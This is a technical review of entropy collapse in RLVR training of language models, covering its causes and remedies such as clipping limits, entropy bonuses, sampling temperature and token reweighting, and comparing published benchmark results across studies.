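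Hao and colleagues tested each of the four cases separately, counting tokens with a probability above 0.8 as likely and those below 0.2 as unlikely. In the two cases that should lower entropy, they removed a random 10% of the tokens from the update. In the two that should raise it, they doubled the weight of 10%. All four interventions left entropy higher than in ordinary GRPO, and the effect generally grew with the share of tokens affected. The opposite interventions lowered entropy. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly, at least for tokens well away from the threshold.

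### Two tests of the covariance account

Hao and colleagues also compared their formula and the covariance estimate with the measured entropy change of individual tokens in three models. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the tokens identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.72 for their formula and between 0.04 and 0.08 for the covariance estimate.

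Yu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models using six RLVR methods, and compared the covariance with the change in entropy between consecutive checkpoints. In the 11 runs that didn't break down, the covariance gave the correct sign of the entropy change for 42 of 44 transitions. The rank correlation was 0.986, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

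The two groups tested different quantities. In the covariance account, advantages change the logits, and the changed logits alter the entropy. Yu and colleagues computed Cov(log p, Δz) over the full vocabulary, using the actual logit changes between checkpoints. This tests only the link from logits to entropy, which follows from calculus for any softmax model as long as the changes are small. Their result shows that the changes were small enough for the approximation to work, but it gives no evidence that advantages caused them. The method also can't forecast an update, because it needs the logits from after the update.

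The estimate that Hao and colleagues tested starts from advantages, so it depends on both steps. It also uses a cruder comparison. In the derivation, a token's log-probability is compared with the average at its own position. In the version that Cui and colleagues use for training, the comparison is with the average over all tokens in the batch:

(log p − batch average of log p) · (A − batch average of A)

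This estimate can have the wrong sign at forking positions. For example, a rewarded token might have a probability of 0.3 at a position with an entropy of 2 nats, in a batch whose average log-probability is −0.37. The token is likely for its position, since log p + H = −1.20 + 2 = +0.80, so rewarding it lowers the entropy there. But its log-probability is below the batch average, since −1.20 + 0.37 = −0.83, so the estimate predicts a rise. Hao and colleagues attribute the poor correlation to this kind of error, which occurs because the estimate treats entropy as uniform across the batch.

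In a third test, Jin and colleagues recorded both advantage-based covariances during five training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again found only weak correlations with the change in entropy from step to step. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes that each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, whereas AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales every weight's step according to its recent gradients. That may be part of the problem, but the formula of Hao and colleagues also assumes proportional steps and is far more accurate for individual tokens. The comparison with the batch average is therefore probably the larger source of error for individual tokens.

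The second step of the account, that entropy falls when likely tokens become more probable relative to unlikely ones, is secure. Predicting the fall from advantages is much less reliable. Even the finer formula has a linear correlation of only about 0.4 with the measured changes, so it accounts for less than a fifth of their variance.

### Successful rollouts, repeated updates and narrow data

Jin and colleagues looked for the causes of entropy collapse by changing one part of GRPO at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. With four updates per batch, token entropy ended at 0.018 nats under ordinary GRPO, 0.015 without the tokens that had negative advantages, and 0.88 without those that had positive advantages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with values of 0.038, 0.028 and 2.18. Hao and colleagues also saw entropy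 collapse when they trained only on successes and stay high when they trained only on failures.

Jin and colleagues explain the different effects of successes and failures by how often the model samples each token. Likely tokens come up most often, so a positive advantage mostly promotes tokens that are already likely. Sampling frequency alone can't explain the difference, though, because the size of each change also matters. Suppose every rollout in the three-token example receives an advantage of +1. Nine times in ten, the model samples the first token, and its logit rises by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten, the model samples a different token, and the first token's logit falls by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The changes also cancel with an advantage of −1.

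Clipping upsets this balance. Hao and colleagues counted clipped tokens during the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most were unlikely tokens, whose probability ratios vary more. Clipping therefore removes updates that would have raised entropy when a response succeeds, and updates that would have lowered it when a response fails. When Jin and colleagues switched clipping off, entropy ended at 0.067 nats instead of 0.018. That is still far below the initial 0.37, so clipping explains only part of the fall.

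The number of updates per batch also had a large effect. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two, and 0.018 with four. But with a higher upper clipping limit, a change known as Clip-Higher, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates therefore amplify whichever trend is already there. The experiment can't show how much of this effect comes from training on slightly outdated rollouts, because a run with four updates per batch also changes the weights four times as often.

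To study the training data, Jin and colleagues sorted the problems into 1,000 clusters by the model's internal representation of each one. They built narrow training sets from the largest clusters and compared them with random selections of the same size. All these runs used one update per batch, and the run on the full set ended at an entropy of 0.118 nats.

| Training problems | Final entropy, largest clusters | Final entropy, random selection |
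|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The clustered sets gave lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but the gaps are small and each figure comes from a single run. The number of problems mattered much more, especially below about 1,200. Repetition may explain this as much as narrowness does, since a model that trains for equally long on 616 problems sees each one about 28 times as often as with the full set. The logged entropy also comes from the training problems, and a model can become certain about those without becoming equally certain about new ones. Jin and colleagues found some support for this when they measured entropy on the text of the problems. It fell more on competition mathematics than on instructions from a different domain.

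### Numerical precision

Rounding errors can also push entropy down. To save memory and time, trainers store many numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to only two to three decimal digits. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces one such error to a default setting in Accelerate, a widely used Hugging Face training library. This setting rounds the model's final outputs to BF16 even if the preceding calculation used 32 bits.

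The rounding matters because GRPO computes the importance ratio from the difference between two log-probabilities. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, and in that range BF16 can only represent multiples of 1/32. The ratio therefore moves in steps of about 3%, which is coarse when clipping starts at a 20% change. In the paper's experiments, the overall effect was to tighten the upper clipping limit and loosen the lower one. Unlikely tokens therefore gain less in successful rollouts and lose more in failed ones. Both changes reduce entropy, as the four cases imply. The rounding had no measurable effect on fully on-policy algorithms, which don't need the ratio. Users can avoid the problem by setting the library to keep the outputs in full precision.

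Lower precision doesn't always make entropy fall faster. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) compares BF16 with two ways of training in 8-bit formats. Under one of them, entropy fell by 74% in 32 steps, while the training reward was the highest of the three. Under the other, MXFP8, entropy fell more slowly than with BF16. To rule out a measurement error, the researchers used BF16 to generate text from the weights trained in MXFP8. The average negative log-probability of that text fell by 30%, compared with 54% in the run that used BF16 throughout, so the difference was in the weights. The MXFP8 run's final reward and test accuracy were close to those with BF16. The runs were too short to show whether the MXFP8 model was exploring more or just learning more slowly.

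## How can entropy be kept from collapsing?

A trainer can slow the fall in entropy by changing how far an update may move a token's probability, adding a reward for uncertainty, sampling rollouts at a higher temperature, or weakening the updates that lower entropy most. All of these methods can raise entropy too far. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) trained a Qwen model on OTT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text, and filtered updates by their estimated effect on entropy. The reward collapsed after about 700 steps when the filter let through more of the updates that raise entropy, and after about 150 steps when it blocked more of those that lower it.

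### Raising the upper clipping limit

GRPO's clipping rule limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so the most a token can gain is proportional to its old probability. With the usual bound of 0.2, one batch can raise a token from 0.01 only to 0.012. The upper limit never affects a token at 0.9, because it would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. In *DAPO*'s training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

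DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, replaces the single bound with two, so that the clip function becomes

clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28

DAPO raises the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. If it rose to its limit in every batch, it would reach 0.5 after 22 batches under the old bound and 16 under the new one. DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

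Clip-Higher raised DAPO's score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%, and dynamic sampling produced the largest single gain, 8 points. The developers added the changes one after another, so each gain depends on the order, and they don't report how much the scores vary between runs.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that if every token's ratio stays within DAPO's limits, the entropy at a position can fall by at most 20% and rise by at most 28% in one batch. Clipping doesn't strictly guarantee that ratios stay within those limits, but the asymmetry helps explain why Clip-Higher favours higher entropy.

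Clip-Higher has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore directly rescales the updates that raise and lower entropy, which works without ratios. Clip-Higher also seems to need enough data, since it did little to prevent the collapse in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training on few examples.

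### The lower limit works the other way

Jin and colleagues compared five clipping settings in otherwise identical runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem:

| Setting | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
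| Clip-Lower | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Clip-Higher left entropy 30 times higher than with the default clipping. Removing both clipping limits had a much smaller effect, probably because failed rollouts could then lower the probability of unlikely tokens without limit. Clip-Higher had the best pass@64 but was a point less accurate than the default. Each setting was run only once, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

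In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of clipping from that of learning by analysing training with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. They proved that the upper limit then lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided that one token dominates at the position. Most positions meet this condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they ran the same training on a network with random weights, whose next-token probabilities are almost equal, entropy barely changed. With both limits set to 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, so pretrained models lost entropy even under random rewards.

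The proof assumes simplified updates, so Park and colleagues also tested the effect with true rewards and the AdamW optimizer. They made four copies of a model and its optimizer after one update, then changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper clipping limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings. With both limits, pass@32 averaged 53.5% on four benchmarks and accuracy averaged 38.0%. The averages were 58.5% and 38.2% without the upper limit, and 50.2% and 35.6% without the lower one. Removing the upper limit looks risky, though. The three runs without it had a standard deviation of 11 points in MATH500 accuracy, compared with 2 with both limits, so at least one run must have gone badly.

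### Limits that change during training

A fixed upper limit of 1.28 also gives more room to tokens that are already fairly likely. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, instead make the bound depend on the token's current probability p:

ε(p) = α·p + β, with α negative

The bound is wider for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. Applying this rule to the upper limit steadily raises entropy, while applying it to the lower limit steadily reduces entropy because failed rollouts can then make unlikely tokens even less likely. A trainer can therefore raise or lower entropy by switching between the two.

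Chen and colleagues tested three schedules. The first raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. The second lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses, and lowers it again at the end. The third is a feedback rule that widens the upper limit when entropy drops to 20% of its initial value, and widens the lower limit when entropy exceeds a ceiling that falls during training.

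On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rise-then-fall schedule did best, averaging 56.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for Clip-Higher and 51.4% for GRPO. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the feedback rule did best, averaging 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for Clip-Higher and 47.4% for rise-then-fall. A user would therefore have to know in advance which schedule suits a model. Chen and colleagues recommend rise-then-fall for models that have already had supervised training, but two models are little evidence for such a rule.

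*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proposes two feedback methods that hold entropy near a target. ADAPO adjusts the clipping limits, while REPO adjusts the advantages. They achieved the best results among runs with several updates per batch and closed the gap to fully on-policy training. Fixing the rounding errors in the importance ratio was enough by itself to achieve record scores on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps.

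### Entropy bonuses

An older remedy adds the token entropy H to the objective:

J_total = J_GRPO + α·H(π_θ)

The coefficient α sets how much reward the trainer gives up for extra uncertainty. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different values of α. A larger coefficient improved accuracy on hard competition problems but reduced it on the easy problems in GSM8K. When α was 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and the responses became much longer. A bonus can also seem to work for a long time before it fails, as in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, where entropy exploded only in the later stages.

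This fragility arises partly because the bonus pushes hardest where the model is already uncertain. At a position with two possible tokens, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the likelier token's logit is −0.20 when that token has probability 0.9, but only −0.007 when it has probability 0.999. A coefficient large enough to restore entropy in a nearly deterministic model is therefore about 29 times too large for a moderately uncertain one. The bonus also does not distinguish useful alternatives from nonsense, since entropy is highest when all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

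An adaptive coefficient switches the bonus on only when entropy is too low. Jin and colleagues describe the rule from Skywork-OR1, an openly released family of reasoning models. With a target entropy δ and a step size β, the rule at training step k is

αₖ = cₖ if Hₖ < δ, and 0 otherwise

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + β if Hₖ < δ, and cₖ − β otherwise

When Jin and colleagues set the target to the model's initial entropy of 0.366 nats, entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy reached 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and pass@64 rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. With a target of 0.2 nats, accuracy was only 43.1%, so anyone using the adaptive rule still has to choose a good target instead of a good coefficient.

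Zhang and colleagues set the target to a fraction τ of the initial entropy, because that starting value differs between models, datasets and temperatures. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), updates a global coefficient and then scales it for each problem q by the share g(q) of its rollouts that succeeded:

αₖ₊₁ = max(0, αₖ + η·sign(τ·H₀ − Hₖ))

λ(q) = αₖ · max(0, ρ − g(q)) / ρ

Here H₀ is the initial entropy, η the step size, and λ(q) the coefficient for the problem. By default, ρ is 0.2 and τ is 0.4. In a group of 16 rollouts, a problem with no successes would get the full bonus, one with two successes would get 37.5% of it, and one with four or more would get none.

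On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 46.0% with GRPO, 48.8% with a tuned fixed coefficient, 53.5% with the adaptive target alone, and 55.4% with the full method. Applying the bonus only to problems on which every rollout had failed gave the best result, 55.8%. GRPO learns nothing from these problems, so the bonus may help there by shifting probability away from the failed attempts.

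### Sampling temperature

The trainer can also keep the objective unchanged and sample at a higher temperature. Temperature T changes each probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1.2, the probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, and the entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.47 nats. Polaris, a training recipe from 2025, raises the temperature when entropy drops.

Raising the sampling temperature does little once entropy has collapsed. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and its only alternative 0.001, a temperature of 1.2 raises the alternative to just 0.003. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) therefore trains the collapsed model to reproduce its own next-token distribution at a temperature of 1.2, then resumes RLVR. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this reached a higher reward than continuing DAPO.

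Applying a temperature only during sampling can also change entropy in unintended ways, as can top-p and top-k, which restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) attribute this to updates that no longer cancel out. When every token has the same positive advantage, frequent small rises in a likely token's logit normally balance rare large falls. If top-p removes the rare tokens, the falls never happen, so a positive advantage sharpens the distribution and a negative one flattens it. Temperatures below 1 act in the same direction as top-p, and temperatures above 1 act in the opposite direction.

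GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but not necessarily over their tokens, because responses differ in length. Suppose a successful rollout has 1,000 tokens with an advantage of +1, and a failed one has 3,000 tokens with −1. If every token counts equally, the average advantage is −0.5, which raises entropy under top-p sampling. Responses that reach the length limit strongly affect this average. In a 2-billion-parameter model, entropy rose when the trainer counted them as failures and fell when it excluded them from the update. Without top-p and top-k, the two treatments gave indistinguishable results.

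Setting the average advantage to zero only delayed an entropy explosion in 100-step runs, because other parts of the mismatch remained. A more complete fix is to compute the update from the distribution that the trainer sampled from. This means dividing the model's logits by the sampling temperature during the update and, if sampling uses top-p or top-k, restricting the model's probabilities to the tokens that sampling allowed. After ten steps, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with this restriction scored 8.8 points higher in accuracy than in the uncorrected run.

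### Restricting a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the methods of Cui and colleagues, score each token with the batch-average covariance estimate. The highest scores go to tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both far above or both far below average. Clip-Cov randomly picks a small number of tokens whose scores lie within a chosen range and removes them from the update (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty for them. *What Broke & Why* describes a Clip-Cov run, used to train an agent, in which the share of tokens removed was 0.0002, or 200 in a batch of a million, with scores between 1 and 5. Entropy in that run declined slowly from 0.73 to 0.64 instead of collapsing.

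verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page of the training library verl, lists Cui and colleagues' averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. On the larger model, KL-Cov scored 36.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.8% for GRPO, although Clip-Higher also reached 35.6%.

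It is less clear that the choice of tokens matters. The score is a poor predictor of entropy change for individual tokens. Jin and colleagues tested a cruder method that randomly removes some tokens with positive advantages, and its accuracy was nearly the same as Clip-Cov's (44.9% against 45.0%). But Clip-Cov kept entropy higher, at 0.21 nats compared with 0.06, and had a better pass@64, 75.8% compared with 73.1%.

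Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, attribute entropy collapse to early overconfidence at a few decision points in the reasoning, and apply a KL penalty to about 5% of tokens. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks across several model sizes and architectures.

### Reweighting the updates

Successful rollouts cause most of the fall in entropy, so Jin and colleagues use Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the version that adjusts λ according to entropy, λ starts at 0, so the model at first learns only from failures. After each step, λ falls by 0.05 if entropy is below 0.2 nats and rises by 0.05 otherwise.

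Entropy ended at 0.19 nats, close to the target. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.7%, the highest of any method in the study but only 0.7 points above GRPO. The training data contained only mathematics, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO.

Hao and colleagues reweight every token according to the size of the entropy change Ω that their formula predicts for it. Their method, STEER, multiplies the token's loss by

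λ = exp(−α · |Ω| / largest |Ω| in the batch)

STEER sets α so that the token with the largest predicted change in entropy gets a weight of 0.7. A token with half that change gets 0.84, and most tokens have weights close to 1. The method slows large rises in entropy as well as large falls, and it has no target entropy level.

STEER scored 48.6% on six benchmarks, averaged over two runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 45.7% for Clip-Cov. It still scored 48.5% with the clipping limits almost removed. In that setting, GRPO's entropy collapsed, and an entropy bonus made entropy rise rapidly. STEER's dependence on the batch maximum may be a weakness, because a single extreme token can bring the weights of all the others close to 1.

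### Larger advantages for uncertain tokens

Some methods increase the advantage of tokens at high-entropy positions, on the theory that this encourages exploration where several next tokens are plausible. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy had begun to fall, two of these methods, Entropy-Adv and GTPO, made it collapse faster than GRPO did.

This follows from their formula, in which rewarding a token with probability 0.3 at a position with 2 nats of entropy lowers the entropy there by 0.17 units, while rewarding a token with probability 0.9 at a position with 0.36 nats lowers it by only 0.02. Entropy therefore changes most at uncertain positions, and a larger advantage increases the change without reversing it. If most updates at these positions favour the likelier options, larger advantages make the model commit to one option sooner.

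Faster collapse doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Entropy-Adv ended with slightly less entropy than GRPO but was 0.6 points more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Entropy-Adv was 3.2 points less accurate than GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points more accurate on the 8-billion-parameter one.

### What developers disclose

Developers' technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe various ways to control entropy. ByteDance's DAPO uses lower and upper clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 and no entropy bonus. According to Park and colleagues, NVIDIA's ProRL combines Clip-Higher with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that most recent RLVR systems omit the entropy bonus because it is too sensitive to its coefficient. Skywork-OR1 keeps the bonus but adapts the coefficient using a target entropy, such as 0.2.

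Other developers changed which tokens contribute to the update. Chen and colleagues explain that CISPO, the method of MiniMax-M1, caps the importance ratio as a weight instead of dropping tokens outside the clipping limits, so those tokens still contribute. Jin and colleagues report that QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, uses a rule called AEPO that switches off learning from failed rollouts depending on the current entropy. Positive-Advantage Reweighting applies the same kind of control to successful rollouts.

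Several developers also correct for the mismatch between sampling and training. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek, Microsoft AI, Xiaomi and Cognition record which tokens top-p or top-k sampling allowed and apply the same restriction during the update. This removes an unintended source of entropy change, but it doesn't stop the ordinary decline in entropy.

### Comparisons on equal terms

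Several of these studies tested the same methods, so their results can be set side by side. The table gives the gain in average accuracy over each study's own GRPO run, in percentage points:

| Study and model | Clip-Higher | Fixed bonus | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Study's own best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | – | +1.8 | +2.0 | +2.0 (KL-Cov) |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | – | +4.5 | +6.4 | +6.4 (KL-Cov) |
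| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | – | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.4 | – | +6.2 | +1.7 | +7.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | +5.3 | +2.8 | +9.0 | +2.4 | +9.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.2 | −1.0 | +1.7 | – | +4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | – | +1.7 |

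In every row, the study's own method ranks first. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so these rankings are weak evidence that any of the methods is best. The order of the established methods also varies across rows. KL-Cov beats Clip-Cov only in the study that introduced both, and Clip-Cov's gain ranges from −0.7 to +9.0 points.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues compared GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other training methods. None was their own, which makes the comparison less likely to be biased. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with the same optimizer and sampling settings. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on the smaller model (27.8%) and KL-Cov on the larger one (35.7%), where the Clip-Cov run broke down. DAPO had the highest accuracy on MATH500 with one attempt per problem (77.2%), but KL-Cov solved more of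 the problems within 64 attempts (94.0%, compared with 92.6% for DAPO).

Yu and colleagues' comparison is limited because they ran each method only once per model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. They also scored a single answer per problem on five benchmarks, including two AIME sets of 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME problem raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

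## Does higher entropy mean better exploration?

Methods that keep entropy from collapsing rest on the assumption that a model needs entropy to keep improving. The best-known evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who found that accuracy rises as entropy falls and levels off when entropy nears zero. In later experiments, however, accuracy rose while entropy stayed level or increased. Several groups have therefore asked which part of a model's uncertainty matters for exploration.

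### Trading entropy for accuracy

For training runs without entropy control, Cui and colleagues describe the relation between token entropy H and validation accuracy R with one formula:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

They fitted the constants a and b for each model. The constants varied smoothly with model size and barely changed when the training algorithm was REINFORCE or PRIME instead of GRPO. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so the highest accuracy the formula allows is b − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, predicted accuracy is 18% at 0.5 nats, 45% at 0.1 nats, and at most 50%.

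Constants fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%. Most of the entropy was lost in the first 200 steps, which also brought 76% of the eventual gain in accuracy.

This is a strong regularity, but it doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. In an ordinary run, entropy falls and accuracy rises, both quickly at first and then slowly, so a smooth curve will connect them whatever the cause. A better test is to change the entropy and see whether accuracy still follows the curve. With KL-Cov, Cui and colleagues' own method, it doesn't. According to verl, KL-Cov kept entropy far higher than GRPO did and still scored better on average. With the same a and b, higher entropy would have meant lower accuracy. So the ceiling applies to ordinary training, and a different training method can exceed it.

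Jin and colleagues' experiments show that a model can improve without losing entropy. In their run with an adaptive entropy bonus, which held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. It finished higher than in an ordinary GRPO run, where accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off as entropy collapsed.

They also computed rank correlations between entropy and benchmark scores for models trained only on mathematics:

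| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only LiveCodeBench has a strongly negative value in the first column, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower entropy. On four of the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy had a stronger positive relation to pass@64 than to accuracy. This makes sense if entropy partly reflects how much a model's attempts differ, since varied attempts help only when the model gets several. The pattern disappears outside mathematics, so a trainer can't use entropy as a general substitute for testing the model.

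### Overconfidence

A model that loses entropy also becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token that models gave to their correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses. After GRPO, both correct and incorrect responses had higher probabilities than before, and the gap between them had narrowed.

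The rise adds little to the entropy curve, because the average negative log-probability of tokens a model samples from its own distribution is an estimate of its token entropy. The narrower gap is more informative. It means that the model's confidence is a weaker indicator of whether an answer is right, so picking the best of several attempts by log-probability becomes less accurate.

To test whether entropy caused the overconfidence, Jin and colleagues trained models with different entropy coefficients. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse than under GRPO. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it more. Because they changed the coefficient deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than the benchmark correlations. The result concerns how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which is narrower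 than calibration in the usual sense, where answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Yu and colleagues argue that the total amount of entropy is the wrong thing to watch. A fall can mean that the model has stopped making mistakes, that it has settled on one way of wording a solution, or that it has lost a correct strategy. They separate these cases by splitting the entropy of whole rollouts. If p is the probability of success, then

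H = h(p) + (1 − p)·H(failures) + p·[H(strategies) + H(wording)]

The first term, h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p), is the uncertainty over whether the attempt will succeed. The second is the variety among failed attempts. The bracketed terms split the variety among successful attempts into variety in strategy and variety in how each strategy is written out. The full version adds terms for rollouts that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, which a verifier will accept if it checks only the final answer.

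An invented example shows why the total can mislead. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its failures are 100 equally likely texts, and its successes use two equally likely strategies, each with ten equally likely wordings. Training then raises the success rate to 90%. In one outcome the model keeps both strategies, and in the other it keeps only one but has twenty wordings for it. The entries are in nats:

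| Part of the entropy | Before training | Two strategies remain | One strategy remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety among failures | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Variety among strategies | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Variety of wording | 1.15 | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Total (before rounding) | 4.49 | 3.48 | 3.48 |

Total entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, although only the second model has lost a way of solving the problem. Measuring total entropy also would not detect a model that deliberately avoided an approach while varying its wording.

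The token entropy in training logs is a weighted average of the token entropy of successful rollouts and that of failed rollouts, with weights p and 1 − p, where p is the success rate. If failures have a token entropy of 0.6 nats and successes 0.3, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% lowers the logged figure from 0.51 to 0.39, even if neither kind of rollout changes.

Real models show such a gap. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six methods each, then sampled responses from the 12 final models to a fixed set of 200 problems. Failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models. Failures tend to come from harder problems, so the researchers also compared failed and successful rollouts on the same problem, using the 40 to 57 problems per model that had at least eight of each. The gap remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in ten.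 Part of the usual fall in entropy is therefore probably a side effect of failing less often. The paired test leaves out problems that a model almost always solves or almost always fails, so the size of the gap on those problems is less certain.

The updates that reduce entropy are also concentrated in fewer tokens in failed rollouts than in successful ones. The covariance between a token's log-probability and its update shows how strongly the update lowers entropy. About 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in failed rollouts, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. The 99% figure is too high because tied values made the selected group much larger than 1% for one method.

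### Counting strategies

To measure the loss of strategies, Yu and colleagues group the valid correct solutions to a problem by their core idea. Each group is a solution mode. The effective number of modes is the exponential of the entropy over them:

N = exp(H(strategies))

N is 2 when two strategies are equally common, and 1.38 when one accounts for 90% of the correct solutions and the other for 10%. Mode retention is N after training divided by N before it. If a problem starts with two equally common strategies and the split becomes 79% to 21% after training, its mode retention is 84%.

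| Method | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: retention | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
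| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
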